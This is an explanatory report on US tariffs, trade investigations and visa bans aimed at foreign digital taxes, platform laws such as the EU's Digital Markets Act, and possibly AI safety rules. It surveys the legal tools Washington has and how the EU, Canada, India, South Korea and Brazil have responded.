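# US trade pressure on foreign digital rules and the global spread of AI regulation

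## What is the dispute over foreign digital rules about?

Since 2025 the United States government has used tariffs, trade investigations, trade agreements and visa bans against foreign laws that tax or regulate large technology companies, most of them American. The European Union (EU), whose laws are the main target, says it has a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory. Other governments, including those of Brazil and South Korea, have proposed similar laws. US officials describe their measures as a defence against discrimination, while critics call them economic coercion.

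The balance of transatlantic trade links digital rules, such as those for app stores, to tariffs on goods such as steel. *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* (Scott, 2025) reports that in 2024 the United States had a surplus of $88.6 billion with the EU in services and a deficit of $235.9 billion in goods. Because tariffs apply to goods, Washington can respond to a law that costs Google money by putting tariffs on European steel, whereas a trade war in services would put its own surplus at risk.

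### Three kinds of rule

The oldest dispute is over digital services taxes (DSTs). A DST, like the one France introduced in 2019, taxes the revenue a large technology company earns from users in a country, even if the company makes a loss. Several European governments had put such taxes on hold while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked on an agreement on a global standard. Scott reports that their interest in DSTs revived after the Trump administration pulled out of the agreement.

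US objections to these taxes go back to the first Trump administration. In 2019 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of the French tax, saying that its structure and French officials' statements suggested that it unfairly targeted American companies. A year later USTR opened investigations of taxes in ten more jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the EU. According to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* (2020), these taxes applied mainly or only to companies with large worldwide revenue.

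Platform rules govern how large online services compete and handle content. The EU has two such laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and risks to the public, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The entry test for the DMA is mostly arithmetic, as ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* explains. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that backs the US position.) A company qualifies if it meets two conditions:

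- Its yearly sales in the EU have not fallen below €7.5 billion for three years running, or its market value reached €75 billion in the last year.
- It runs a core service, such as a search engine or an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

A gatekeeper must let other companies' services work with its own and let users take their data elsewhere. It may not favour its own products over rivals' or stop businesses on its platform from steering customers to offers outside it. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that Google had broken the law on two of these points, search ranking and steering (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*).

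AI rules are the newest kind. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it applies to developers of general-purpose models, the broad systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and adds safety duties for the most capable models. Those duties include testing a model for severe risks, managing those risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. They matter most to frontier developers, the companies that train these models, and most of those companies are in the United States. Apart from fines, the safety duties raise no money for European governments, and they do not require developers to open their products to competitors.

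### When does trade pressure count as coercion?

The EU legally defines economic coercion in *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows the EU to take countermeasures. Under Article 2(1), economic coercion exists where a non-EU country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to prevent a particular act by the EU or a member state, or to make it adopt, change or end one, and thereby interferes in "legitimate sovereign choices". *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, by the law firm Houthoff, splits this into three conditions that must all hold: a measure or a threat, an aim of changing a decision, and interference with a legitimate choice.

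In June 2025 the United States put a 50 percent tariff on European steel and aluminium. On a visit to Brussels that November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of talks about rolling back EU tech rules and promised "a cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). But *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (Corlin, 2025) reports that he asked, when speaking to reporters, for a "more balanced" application of the rules and not for their removal.

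The regulation covers omissions as well as actions, so keeping a tariff in place until the other side gives way can count as a measure or threat, even though Lutnick threatened nothing new and could say that the United States was offering a discount. The aim is plain from Lutnick's own words. The milder version of his demand still qualifies, although it concerned only enforcement, because a "particular act" can be any legal or other act of a public body, even a statement of its position.

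The offer fairly clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third depends on whether the US complaint of discrimination is sound. In judging whether the conditions are met, EU institutions must consider how severe the pressure is and whether it belongs to a pattern, which would count against Washington. They must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. US officials would say yes to both, because discrimination against foreign firms is a standard complaint in trade law and USTR says it has raised this complaint with the EU for years. A formal finding would need a proposal from the Commission and a qualified majority of member states in the Council.

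### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained in Brussels that in many cases the EU's digital rules affect American companies almost exclusively, European Newsroom reported. Eunews (2025) reported a stronger charge, that the thresholds are "often set" to produce that result. At the end of 2025, the European Commission listed seven gatekeepers under the DMA: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. ITIF counts five of them as American, and Booking could be a sixth, since Booking.com is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent company. ITIF also objects that the DMA does not require a regulator to prove that a company dominates its market, as ordinary competition law does, and that a gatekeeper cannot defend a banned practice by showing that it helps competition.

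The dispute is also about fines, which under the DMA can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeat offences. A company with €300 billion of yearly turnover worldwide, €60 billion of it in the EU, could be fined up to €30 billion for a first offence. That is half its yearly EU turnover, and most of the turnover used to calculate it comes from customers outside the EU. The fines so far have been far below the ceiling, each well under 1 percent of the company's yearly turnover. The first two under the DMA, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Google fine of July 2026 was €890 million, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

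Each country that copies the EU's laws can add to the same few companies' costs, with another regulator, another set of product changes and another possible fine. The United Kingdom passed a similar law in 2024 and has applied it to Apple's and Google's mobile systems. Japan has one for smartphone software, and Brazil, South Korea and Australia have considered their own. *The New Containment Doctrine*, a paper by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this spread explains much of the administration's urgency. It argues that the administration cannot undo the laws in the EU, so it is trying to stop other countries from copying them.

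European officials reply that the thresholds do not depend on nationality. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told the American visitors in November 2025 that the rules are the same for every company in the single market, wherever it comes from. The list of gatekeepers includes a Chinese company, ByteDance, and by ITIF's own count a European one. The rest of the list reflects company size, and almost any rule for the very largest platforms will apply mainly to American companies. ITIF itself cites a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which found that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Scott also points out that US authorities have brought lawsuits at home that mirror the European allegations, which weakens the view that Brussels invented the offences to collect fines.

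This does not fully settle the argument, because a rule can be neutral on paper and still discriminate in practice. If legislators first decided whom they wanted to regulate and then drew the line just below those companies, the neutral wording would prove little. Evidence of intent would help settle the question, as would a European company that does the same things with similar market power and escapes only because of where the line falls. For the French tax, US officials could at least point to what French officials had said. The case against the DMA rests more on which companies ended up above the threshold, and Draghi's figure gives an innocent explanation for that.

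There is also some evidence that Washington objects to more than discrimination. ITIF concedes that some of the foreign copies lack high revenue thresholds and so may apply to smaller domestic firms too. South Korea wrote a much narrower bill about contracts between platforms and merchants, partly to avoid a confrontation. According to CSIS, the bill still drew American pressure.

### From the 2025 memorandum to December 2026

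The present campaign began in February 2025 with a White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), which made it US policy to impose tariffs and take other action when a foreign government places a discriminatory or disproportionate fine, tax or other burden on American companies. President Trump also told USTR to decide whether to reopen its investigations of six countries' digital taxes, and ordered a review of whether European rules undermine free speech. An accompanying fact sheet named the DMA and the DSA, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In July 2025 the US and the EU agreed a trade deal with a 15 percent tariff on most European goods. In late August, days after they published the details, Trump put "all countries with digital taxes, legislation, rules, or regulations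 on notice" and threatened substantial additional tariffs unless they removed them. The Commission replied that regulation was its sovereign right. In November Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs if the EU eased its tech rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, refused the same day, saying the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). In December USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies.

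The tone softened for a while in the spring of 2026. In April Šefčovič said that the EU could make no concessions on its legislation but was ready to talk (Euronews, 2026), and Greer spoke of the first real discussions ever on the DMA. In June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, 25 members of Congress wrote to the President asking him to act against Europe's tech rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The Google fine followed within days. On 24 July Trump announced an investigation of the EU under Section 301, the part of US trade law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). In October Penfrat (2026) cited a POLITICO report that Washington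 had again refused to lower steel tariffs unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. In November USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies, including the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity, a matter separate from digital law, and proposed new tariffs (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). As of December 2026, the DMA and the DSA are still in force, Washington is still withholding relief on steel, and a European concession on digital rules would not by itself remove the other tariffs.

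### Where frontier AI comes in

Almost all of the dispute concerns taxes and platforms, and the February 2025 memorandum does not mention artificial intelligence. But the memorandum lists among its grounds for action any foreign regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies", and a safety rule that delays the release of an AI model would fit that description. Trump's August threat, against digital "rules, or regulations" in general, is at least as broad.

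Some of the companies are the same, too. Google is both a gatekeeper under the DMA and a frontier AI developer. The Commission has also told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that the DMA should cover their cloud computing services, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. In its December 2025 threat, USTR named the French AI developer Mistral among the European firms that had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

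The argument about thresholds would apply to AI rules almost unchanged. ITIF counts 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would still fall mostly on US companies, even if it didn't mention nationality, and a US official could object to it in the same terms Greer used about the DMA. It is a separate question whether US officials do object in this way, and whether other governments hold back because they expect them to. It is also a question whether pressure aimed at taxes and platforms limits what other countries can require of frontier AI developers.

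## Which tools can Washington use against a foreign digital rule?

American law gives the president no general power to punish a country for its regulations. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, so a president can impose one only under a statute that delegates part of that power. Each of these statutes has its own trigger, procedure and limits. During 2025 the Trump administration avoided most of the limits by relying on an emergency law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in February 2026, and the main tool since then has been Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which is also the statute best suited to complaints about digital laws.

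### Section 301, step by step

Section 301, as published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2024), gives USTR two routes to retaliation. If a foreign practice is "unjustifiable", meaning that it breaches the international legal rights of the United States, USTR must normally act, and the retaliation must equal the harm in value. USTR can more easily find that a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce. It may then act when it thinks action appropriate, and the retaliation need not equal the harm in value.

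A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any agreement if it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". The statute gives examples, such as denying American companies fair market opportunities or a fair chance to set up a business, but USTR isn't limited to them. Discriminatory practices include those that deny American goods, services or investment "national treatment" (treatment as good as domestic firms get) or "most-favoured-nation treatment" (as good as any other country's firms get).

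Under these definitions, it matters less in US law than in European politics whether the DMA discriminates. If USTR could not prove discrimination, it could still call the law unreasonable. It could also call an AI safety rule unreasonable even if the rule treated the French developer Mistral exactly as it treated OpenAI. "Commerce" in the statute includes services, transfers of information and American investment abroad, so selling access to a model over the internet almost certainly counts.

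A case goes through six steps:

1. Initiation. A company or other interested party can petition USTR, which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also open a case on its own after consulting its advisory committees.
2. Consultation. USTR must ask the foreign government for talks on the day it opens the case, though it can put this off for up to 90 days to strengthen a petition. If the complaint rests on a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR must turn to that agreement's dispute procedure.
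3. Comments. The public gets at least 30 days' notice to give its views, and a hearing if anyone with an interest asks for one. When USTR considers the matter urgent, it can decide first and take comments afterwards.
4. Determination. USTR has 12 months from initiation to decide whether the practice is actionable and what to do about it. Cases under a trade agreement can take 18.
5. Action. The measures must start within 30 days, but USTR can delay them by up to 180 more if it sees progress or thinks a delay would help to get a settlement. It can impose duties on any goods, whether or not they have anything to do with the dispute. It can also put fees or restrictions on services, or sign an agreement in which the other country drops the practice.
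6. Expiry. Measures lapse after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks in the last 60 days to keep them. USTR can change or end them earlier, at the president's direction.

The president can direct the action at step 5, but the statute doesn't require a vote in Congress at any point. Importers can sue in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York. The foreign government can complain to the World Trade Organization, but this is a weak check because the losing party can appeal to a body that has had no judges since 2020.

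A government that signs an agreement to settle a Section 301 case becomes easier to punish later. USTR monitors the agreement, and if the government doesn't carry it out to USTR's satisfaction, USTR can retaliate after consultations and comments, without a new investigation.

The digital tax cases show that USTR can threaten duties for more than two years without collecting any. According to USTR's chronology, it opened the French case in July 2019, ruled against the tax that December and announced retaliatory duties in July 2020. It suspended them in January 2021, when they were due to start. USTR opened ten more cases in June 2020, dropped four, and a year later announced duties in the other six but suspended them immediately. It ended all the actions in November 2021, after the countries had agreed on a plan for a global tax standard.

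USTR has since worked much faster. It opened investigations of 60 economies over forced labour on 12 March 2026, and duties on their goods began on 24 July, 134 days later, according to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026). The investigation of the EU's digital rules that Trump announced in July, after the Google fine, could in principle move as quickly.

### What the Supreme Court took away

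The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" or "prohibit" imports. No president had used it for tariffs before 2025, when Trump imposed duties of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner and separate duties on several countries, including Brazil. He justified the duties on Brazil partly by citing Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. IEEPA was close to ideal for a digital dispute because the president could choose the country, the rate and the starting date without an investigation or hearing.

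On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the power to "regulate" does not normally include the power to tax, and that none of the other verbs in the same clause allows the president to raise revenue. The decision left the rest of IEEPA intact, so a president can still ban all imports from a country but cannot charge a 1 percent duty on them. A ban on European goods would do so much damage in the United States that few governments would believe the threat.

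The ruling also came late. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful in 2025 but paused their own decisions during the appeals, so importers kept paying. The EU accepted its July 2025 trade deal under the threat of duties that the Supreme Court struck down seven months later. A government under pressure can't count on an American court to strike down tariffs before it has to decide how to respond.

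### How the administration rebuilt the tariffs

Trump replaced the lost tariffs on the day of the ruling. Section 122 of the Trade Act allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits, and he used it to impose a 10 percent surcharge on nearly all imports starting 24 February. The legal basis was weak because a balance-of-payments deficit is not the same as a trade deficit, and the government's own lawyers had told an appeals court in the IEEPA case that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to the president's concerns about trade.

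On 7 May the Court of International Trade ruled two to one against this tariff too. According to Orrick's *Court of International Trade Rules that Global 10% Tariff Is Invalid* (2026), the judges stopped collection only for two importers and the State of Washington, and the appeals court then suspended that order while it considered the government's request for a longer pause. In June WorldNetDaily's *Federal court hands win to Trump in war over tariffs* (2026) reported that a federal court had found the government likely to succeed. That finding probably concerns this appeal. The tariff was due to expire in July, and the remaining dispute is mostly about refunds.

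The forced-labour duties replaced the 10 percent tariff on the day it expired. USTR complained that 60 economies, including the EU and China, had failed to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce a ban. The duties are 10 or 12.5 percent. An economy could get the lower rate by having a full or partial ban, or by having promised one in a reciprocal trade agreement with Washington, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR to Implement Tariffs in Section 301 Forced Labor Investigations* (2026).

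These duties are now being challenged in court as well, where four small businesses and 25 Democratic-led states argue that they far exceed the president's authority (Knauth 2026, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*). The businesses also told the judges that USTR's report does not meet the statute's requirements (Law360, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*). The case appeared to be still open at the start of December. If the challengers win, USTR may have to show more evidence for each country. That would slow sweeping cases, but it would matter less for a case against a digital law, where the provisions are public and companies can document their costs.

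Past rulings also favour the government on Section 301. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for trade cases upheld the Section 301 tariffs on China from Trump's first term (Ringel, 2025, *CIT Outlines Next Steps for China Section 301 Litigation*). When Chief Justice Roberts explained why IEEPA was too vague, he cited Section 301 as an example of Congress delegating tariff power explicitly.

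The most recent measure is the November 2026 tariff proposal on excess manufacturing capacity. USTR opened the underlying cases against 16 economies in March. It found the practices of 14 of them unreasonable and left Mexico and Norway for later. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports a proposed 20 percent duty on China, added to older ones. For the other 13, the new duties would not be added to existing levies, and no rate would exceed the cap in a country's trade deal. The duties could start no earlier than January 2027.

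### Section 338 and discrimination "in fact"

In July 2026 Trump also became the first president to use Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, imposing 50 percent duties on about $20 billion of Canadian goods in a dispute over cars, dairy products and alcohol. Section 338 applies when a country "discriminates in fact" against American commerce and so disadvantages it compared with "any foreign country", according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Announces 50 Percent Tariffs on Some Imports from Canada* (2026). The president makes the finding and must then wait 30 days. National Law Review's *First-Ever Section 338 Tariffs* (2026) adds that the president can go on to ban imports, that the duties have no automatic end date, and that they can fall on products unrelated to the dispute.

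The words "in fact" fit Greer's complaint that neutral thresholds catch mostly American companies, but the comparison with other foreign countries fits it less well. The DMA covers China's ByteDance, and a rule for the most capable AI models would probably cover Chinese developers too. The EU could therefore answer that American firms fare no worse than other foreigners. US lawyers might reply that "any foreign country" includes the one that made the rule, which would add European rivals to the comparison.

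No court had ruled on these questions before the Canadian case, because nobody had used Section 338. Roberts found it "telling" that IEEPA had gone unused for tariffs for almost 50 years, and the same argument could be made about Section 338, which had gone unused for 96. But Section 338 explicitly provides for duties, so it is much safer for the government than IEEPA was.

### Can a tariff on forced labour buy a change in a digital law?

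In principle, USTR acts under Section 301 to end the practice it investigated. USTR should therefore lift a forced-labour duty once a country bans imports made with forced labour, whatever that country's rules on app stores or AI models.

The statute allows other bargains, though. USTR can change or end a discretionary measure if it is "no longer appropriate". It can also sign an agreement in which the other country gives the United States "compensatory trade benefits" instead of dropping the practice. Those benefits should normally go to the industry the practice hurts, but they can go to another if USTR finds that more satisfactory. On a plain reading, a concession to American technology companies could settle a complaint about factory overcapacity.

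The administration already treats the tariffs as part of a larger bargain. ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026) reports that Greer said in November that the overcapacity duties would come at a rate that "maintains the deals we made with them" and that negotiations would continue alongside the duties. Several of those deals contain digital promises, and a country that broke one would risk losing its capped rate, even though the official reason for the tariff is overcapacity or forced labour.

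Washington can probably use a duty imposed on other grounds to press for changes to a foreign digital rule, but doing so openly carries a legal risk. If an official said that an overcapacity duty would fall once the EU changed its Digital Markets Act, importers would have evidence that the duty's stated purpose was a pretext. The president had no such reason to keep quiet under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Officials are now more likely to make the link in private talks than in a public notice, so it is also harder for outsiders to trace why a government dropped a bill.

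### Section 232 and the price of steel

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department has up to 270 days to investigate a product, and the president then has 90 days to decide. The statute sets no maximum tariff rate and no expiry date. The duties on steel, aluminium and cars were imposed under it, and the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect them. The Court contrasted Section 232 with IEEPA because Section 232's text mentions duties.

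Section 232 covers imports, so a foreign law on AI models can't be the ground for a Section 232 tariff. Washington can still use Section 232 in a digital dispute by offering to lower existing duties, as Lutnick did with steel.

### Fees on European service companies

On 16 December 2025, USTR threatened European service companies and named nine that do well in the American market, including SAP, Spotify, DHL and Mistral. Its power to restrict foreign services or charge fees on them comes from Section 301, so it would have to complete the six steps first.

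USTR can also restrict or refuse federal licences for foreign service companies, but only licences granted or applied for after a case begins. That could hurt a foreign airline or bank. Mistral needs no federal licence to sell its models, so USTR would be more likely to impose a fee. So far the Section 301 measures imposed or proposed against the EU have been tariffs on goods, which keep services trade, where the US runs a surplus, out of the dispute. But by naming Mistral, USTR showed that it sees Europe's best-known AI developer as a possible target for retaliation in a dispute about platforms.

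### Visa bans

The State Department can impose visa bans on individuals. On 23 December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Only one of them, Thierry Breton, had been an EU official. He was the commissioner who oversaw the DSA until he left in 2024. The other four ran private organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index are British. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon lead HateAid, a German group.

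Immigration law allows the secretary of state to exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. The secretary doesn't have to investigate or give notice first, and people outside the country have little chance of winning in court. But Ahmed lives in the United States, and within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

All five visa bans concerned online content, but the same legal ground would also cover officials who enforce AI rules. A visa ban does not affect a country's economy, but it could matter to people AI regulators need, such as outside experts who test models and whose careers depend on visiting laboratories in California.

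Export controls on chips and models give Washington further leverage outside trade law. Among the tools above, the differences for a dispute over an AI rule are large:

| Tool | Speed | Legal risk for Washington | Fit for use against an AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301 tariffs | About 4 to 12 months, longer if USTR delays action | Low for a well-documented case; the forced-labour case will test broad ones | Good: "unreasonable" can cover a neutral safety rule |
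| Section 301 fees or limits on services | Same as for tariffs | Low to moderate; little precedent | Fair: could hit Mistral, but invites retaliation against US services |
| Section 338 tariffs | 30 days after the president's finding | Moderate; courts have barely tested it | Fair: needs proof of discrimination, which is harder if Chinese developers are covered too |
| Section 232 tariffs | Up to a year for a new product; existing duties can change quickly | Low | Poor as a legal ground, good as a bargaining chip |
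| Section 122 surcharge | Immediate, for at most 150 days | High; the trade court ruled against it | Poor: tied to the balance of payments |
| IEEPA | Immediate | Tariffs ruled out; import bans remain | Poor: a ban on an ally's goods is hardly credible |
| Visa bans | Immediate | Low for people abroad, higher for US residents | Fair: reaches officials and experts, but puts no pressure on the economy |

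## When have governments given way, and when have they held out?

The US has threatened to punish foreign digital rules far more often than it has done so. USTR opened six Section 301 investigations between January 2025 and October 2026, and only the one on Brazil lists digital trade as a subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). Most governments therefore had to decide what to do about a tax or a bill before they knew whether the threat was serious.

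### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's 3 percent digital services tax became law in June 2024 and applied retroactively from 2022. The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, would have cost American companies about $2 billion. Three days before the deadline, Trump broke off trade talks and said he would announce a new tariff on Canada within a week. Two days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government cancelled the payment and promised to repeal the law, and the talks resumed.

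Canada gained little else by dropping the tax, and it remained exposed to other American grievances. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. In October he broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement. The 50 percent duties of July 2026 arose from the dispute over cars, dairy products and alcohol.

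### India's equalisation levies

India had two digital taxes, a 6 percent levy on online advertising from 2016 and a 2 percent levy on online sales from 2020. The second applied only to foreign companies, so the American charge of discrimination was stronger against it than against most such taxes. In 2021 USTR announced duties over six digital taxes, including the 2 percent levy, and then suspended the duties.

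India ended the 2 percent levy in August 2024, shortly after a truce with Washington over the tax expired, and ended the advertising levy on 1 April 2025. Trump announced a 26 percent tariff on Indian goods the next day. By the end of August 2025 the rate was 50 percent, half of it imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil. India dropped the larger part of its digital taxation while Joe Biden was president, so Trump's tariffs can't explain that decision, even though India is usually counted as a country that gave way.

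### South Korea's platform bill

Washington doesn't want South Korea to pass a platform law that falls mainly on American companies. South Korean lawmakers kept their bill narrow to avoid a clash, but it has come up repeatedly in trade talks. According to ITIF (2026), South Korea promised in its trade deal with Washington not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy. ITIF doubts that such promises are enough, because countries that have made them keep proposing discriminatory rules. It wants the promises enforced through Section 301 cases.

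The only attempt at such a case has been a petition, listed on USTR's web page *Section 301 Investigations*, over South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an American company that runs the country's largest online shop. By October 2026 it had not led to an investigation of South Korea's digital rules. The platform bill still appears to be pending. South Korea has not formally given it up, but Washington gets most of what it asked for if the bill never reaches a final vote.

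### Brazil's digital markets bill

USTR had already been investigating Brazil for two months when the Brazilian government sent its bill to Congress in September 2025, so the bill cannot have prompted the case. The digital complaints in the case were older than the bill. *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil's Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media*, by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes the tariffs, points to Brazil's rules on political misinformation and to Pix, the state-run payment system.

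On 15 July 2026 USTR imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. USTR (2026) gives six grounds, among them digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation, and quotes Greer accusing Brazil of punishing technology companies that refused to censor political speech. The wide exemptions cover agricultural, aerospace, pharmaceutical, energy and industrial products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026).

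American lawmakers had attacked the bill itself well before the tariff. CSIS reported early in 2026 that the US House Judiciary Committee had written to Brazil's finance ministry, calling the bill a nontariff trade barrier that would "mainly capture American platforms". *Republicanos pressionam Trump a reagir contra projeto brasileiro que regula big techs* (Neves, 2026) reported that in July Republican lawmakers asked Trump to bring the bill into the trade talks with Brazil and to respond if it advanced unchanged. In early August the government put off the vote, and Silva gave two accounts of this in The Rio Times on the same day. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (2026) said the government had paused the bill because of American tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying. *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* (2026) said it had kept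 the bill but tightened the criteria so that fewer companies would qualify.

Events have fit the second reading better. At the end of October, after the national elections, the government said it wanted the law passed by December, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Pushes Big Tech Rules Before Year-End* (2026). The lower house approved the bill by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December, according to SOT's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). The bill now goes to the Senate.

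Under the bill, a new department of Cade, Brazil's competition authority, would prepare special obligations for companies of "systemic relevance", and Cade's tribunal would decide on them. The obligations could apply to Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

Deputies rejected several changes that would have met American objections. One would have let Cade designate a company only after a final conviction for breaking competition law, and another would have given Congress the final decision on each designation (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). The Speaker, Hugo Motta, stressed that the text expressly forbids interference with content moderation or free expression (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei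 dos mercados digitais*). That ban addresses Greer's complaint about censorship, although Brazil's own opposition had raised the same complaint. Brazil has so far kept the competition rules but made some concessions on which companies they cover and on speech.

### The European Union

The EU has faced the most threats and has the most to lose in absolute terms. The EU and the US set out their July 2025 trade deal in a joint statement on 21 August. The EU promised to remove its duties on American industrial goods in return for a 15 percent cap on most American tariffs. Both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which European telecoms companies wanted to charge large content providers such as Netflix and Google.

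Giving up the fees was a real concession, though an easy one, because many European governments disliked the idea too. The rest of the digital passage settled nothing. The statement does not mention the DMA or the DSA, and the Commission maintained that neither law was part of the negotiations. USTR had listed both laws as trade barriers that March, so American officials could read "unjustified" as covering them. The Commission considers the laws justified, so it could sign the same sentence without promising to change anything.

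The statement also left the 50 percent steel tariff in place, but it mentioned working together against overcapacity, possibly with quotas that would let some European steel in at a lower rate. It did not tie this to digital rules. Lutnick made that link in November, adding a condition to relief that the EU thought was already under discussion. The EU refused, and the steel tariff has stayed.

The EU kept enforcing its rules, though it showed some signs of hesitation. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, under ordinary competition law. Press reports said that Šefčovič had held up the decision for several days because he was concerned about the trade deal. Trump responded to the fine by threatening a Section 301 investigation. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. The United States later said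 it would join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Going to court is a much milder response than a tariff, and it accepts the EU's own procedure for deciding whether a fine is lawful.

The sharpest clash came on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA over its search engine and app store. Within hours, Washington said the fine put the trade deal at risk and created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says*, 2026). The next day Trump wrote that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff "at the earliest possible moment". He added that his post should serve as notice of an immediate investigation (Superville and Binkley,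 *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

To open a Section 301 case, however, USTR has to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Congressional Research Service updated its list of investigations on 2 November, more than three months after the social media post, and the list contains no case on the EU's digital rules, so USTR had published no such notice at least until the end of October.

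A likely reason USTR has not opened a Section 301 case over the EU's digital rules is that the threat of one is more useful. A tariff above 15 percent would break the cap in the US-EU trade deal and free the EU from its own commitments, and a formal investigation would give USTR 12 months to either impose a tariff or visibly back down. Lack of time or of willingness to confront Europeans is a less likely reason, since USTR opened a case against Germany in June over what it pays for medicines. Even ITIF, which wants Washington to be tough on the DMA, presented a Section 301 case that month as the step to take if talks failed. This explanation is a guess about USTR's motives, and USTR could still publish a notice of investigation at any time.

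The EU has been more flexible about other laws. It narrowed its environmental and human rights rules for supply chains under pressure from businesses, and in August 2026 it pushed back when Washington called the changes insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). European companies would have borne much of the cost of those rules, whereas the DMA's costs fall mostly on foreign companies, and European app developers and online shops stand to gain from it.

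### A simple model of the choice

A government that wants to get the most for its country should keep a rule when

B > p × L

where B is what the rule is worth to the country each year, p is the chance that Washington retaliates, and L is the yearly loss if it does.

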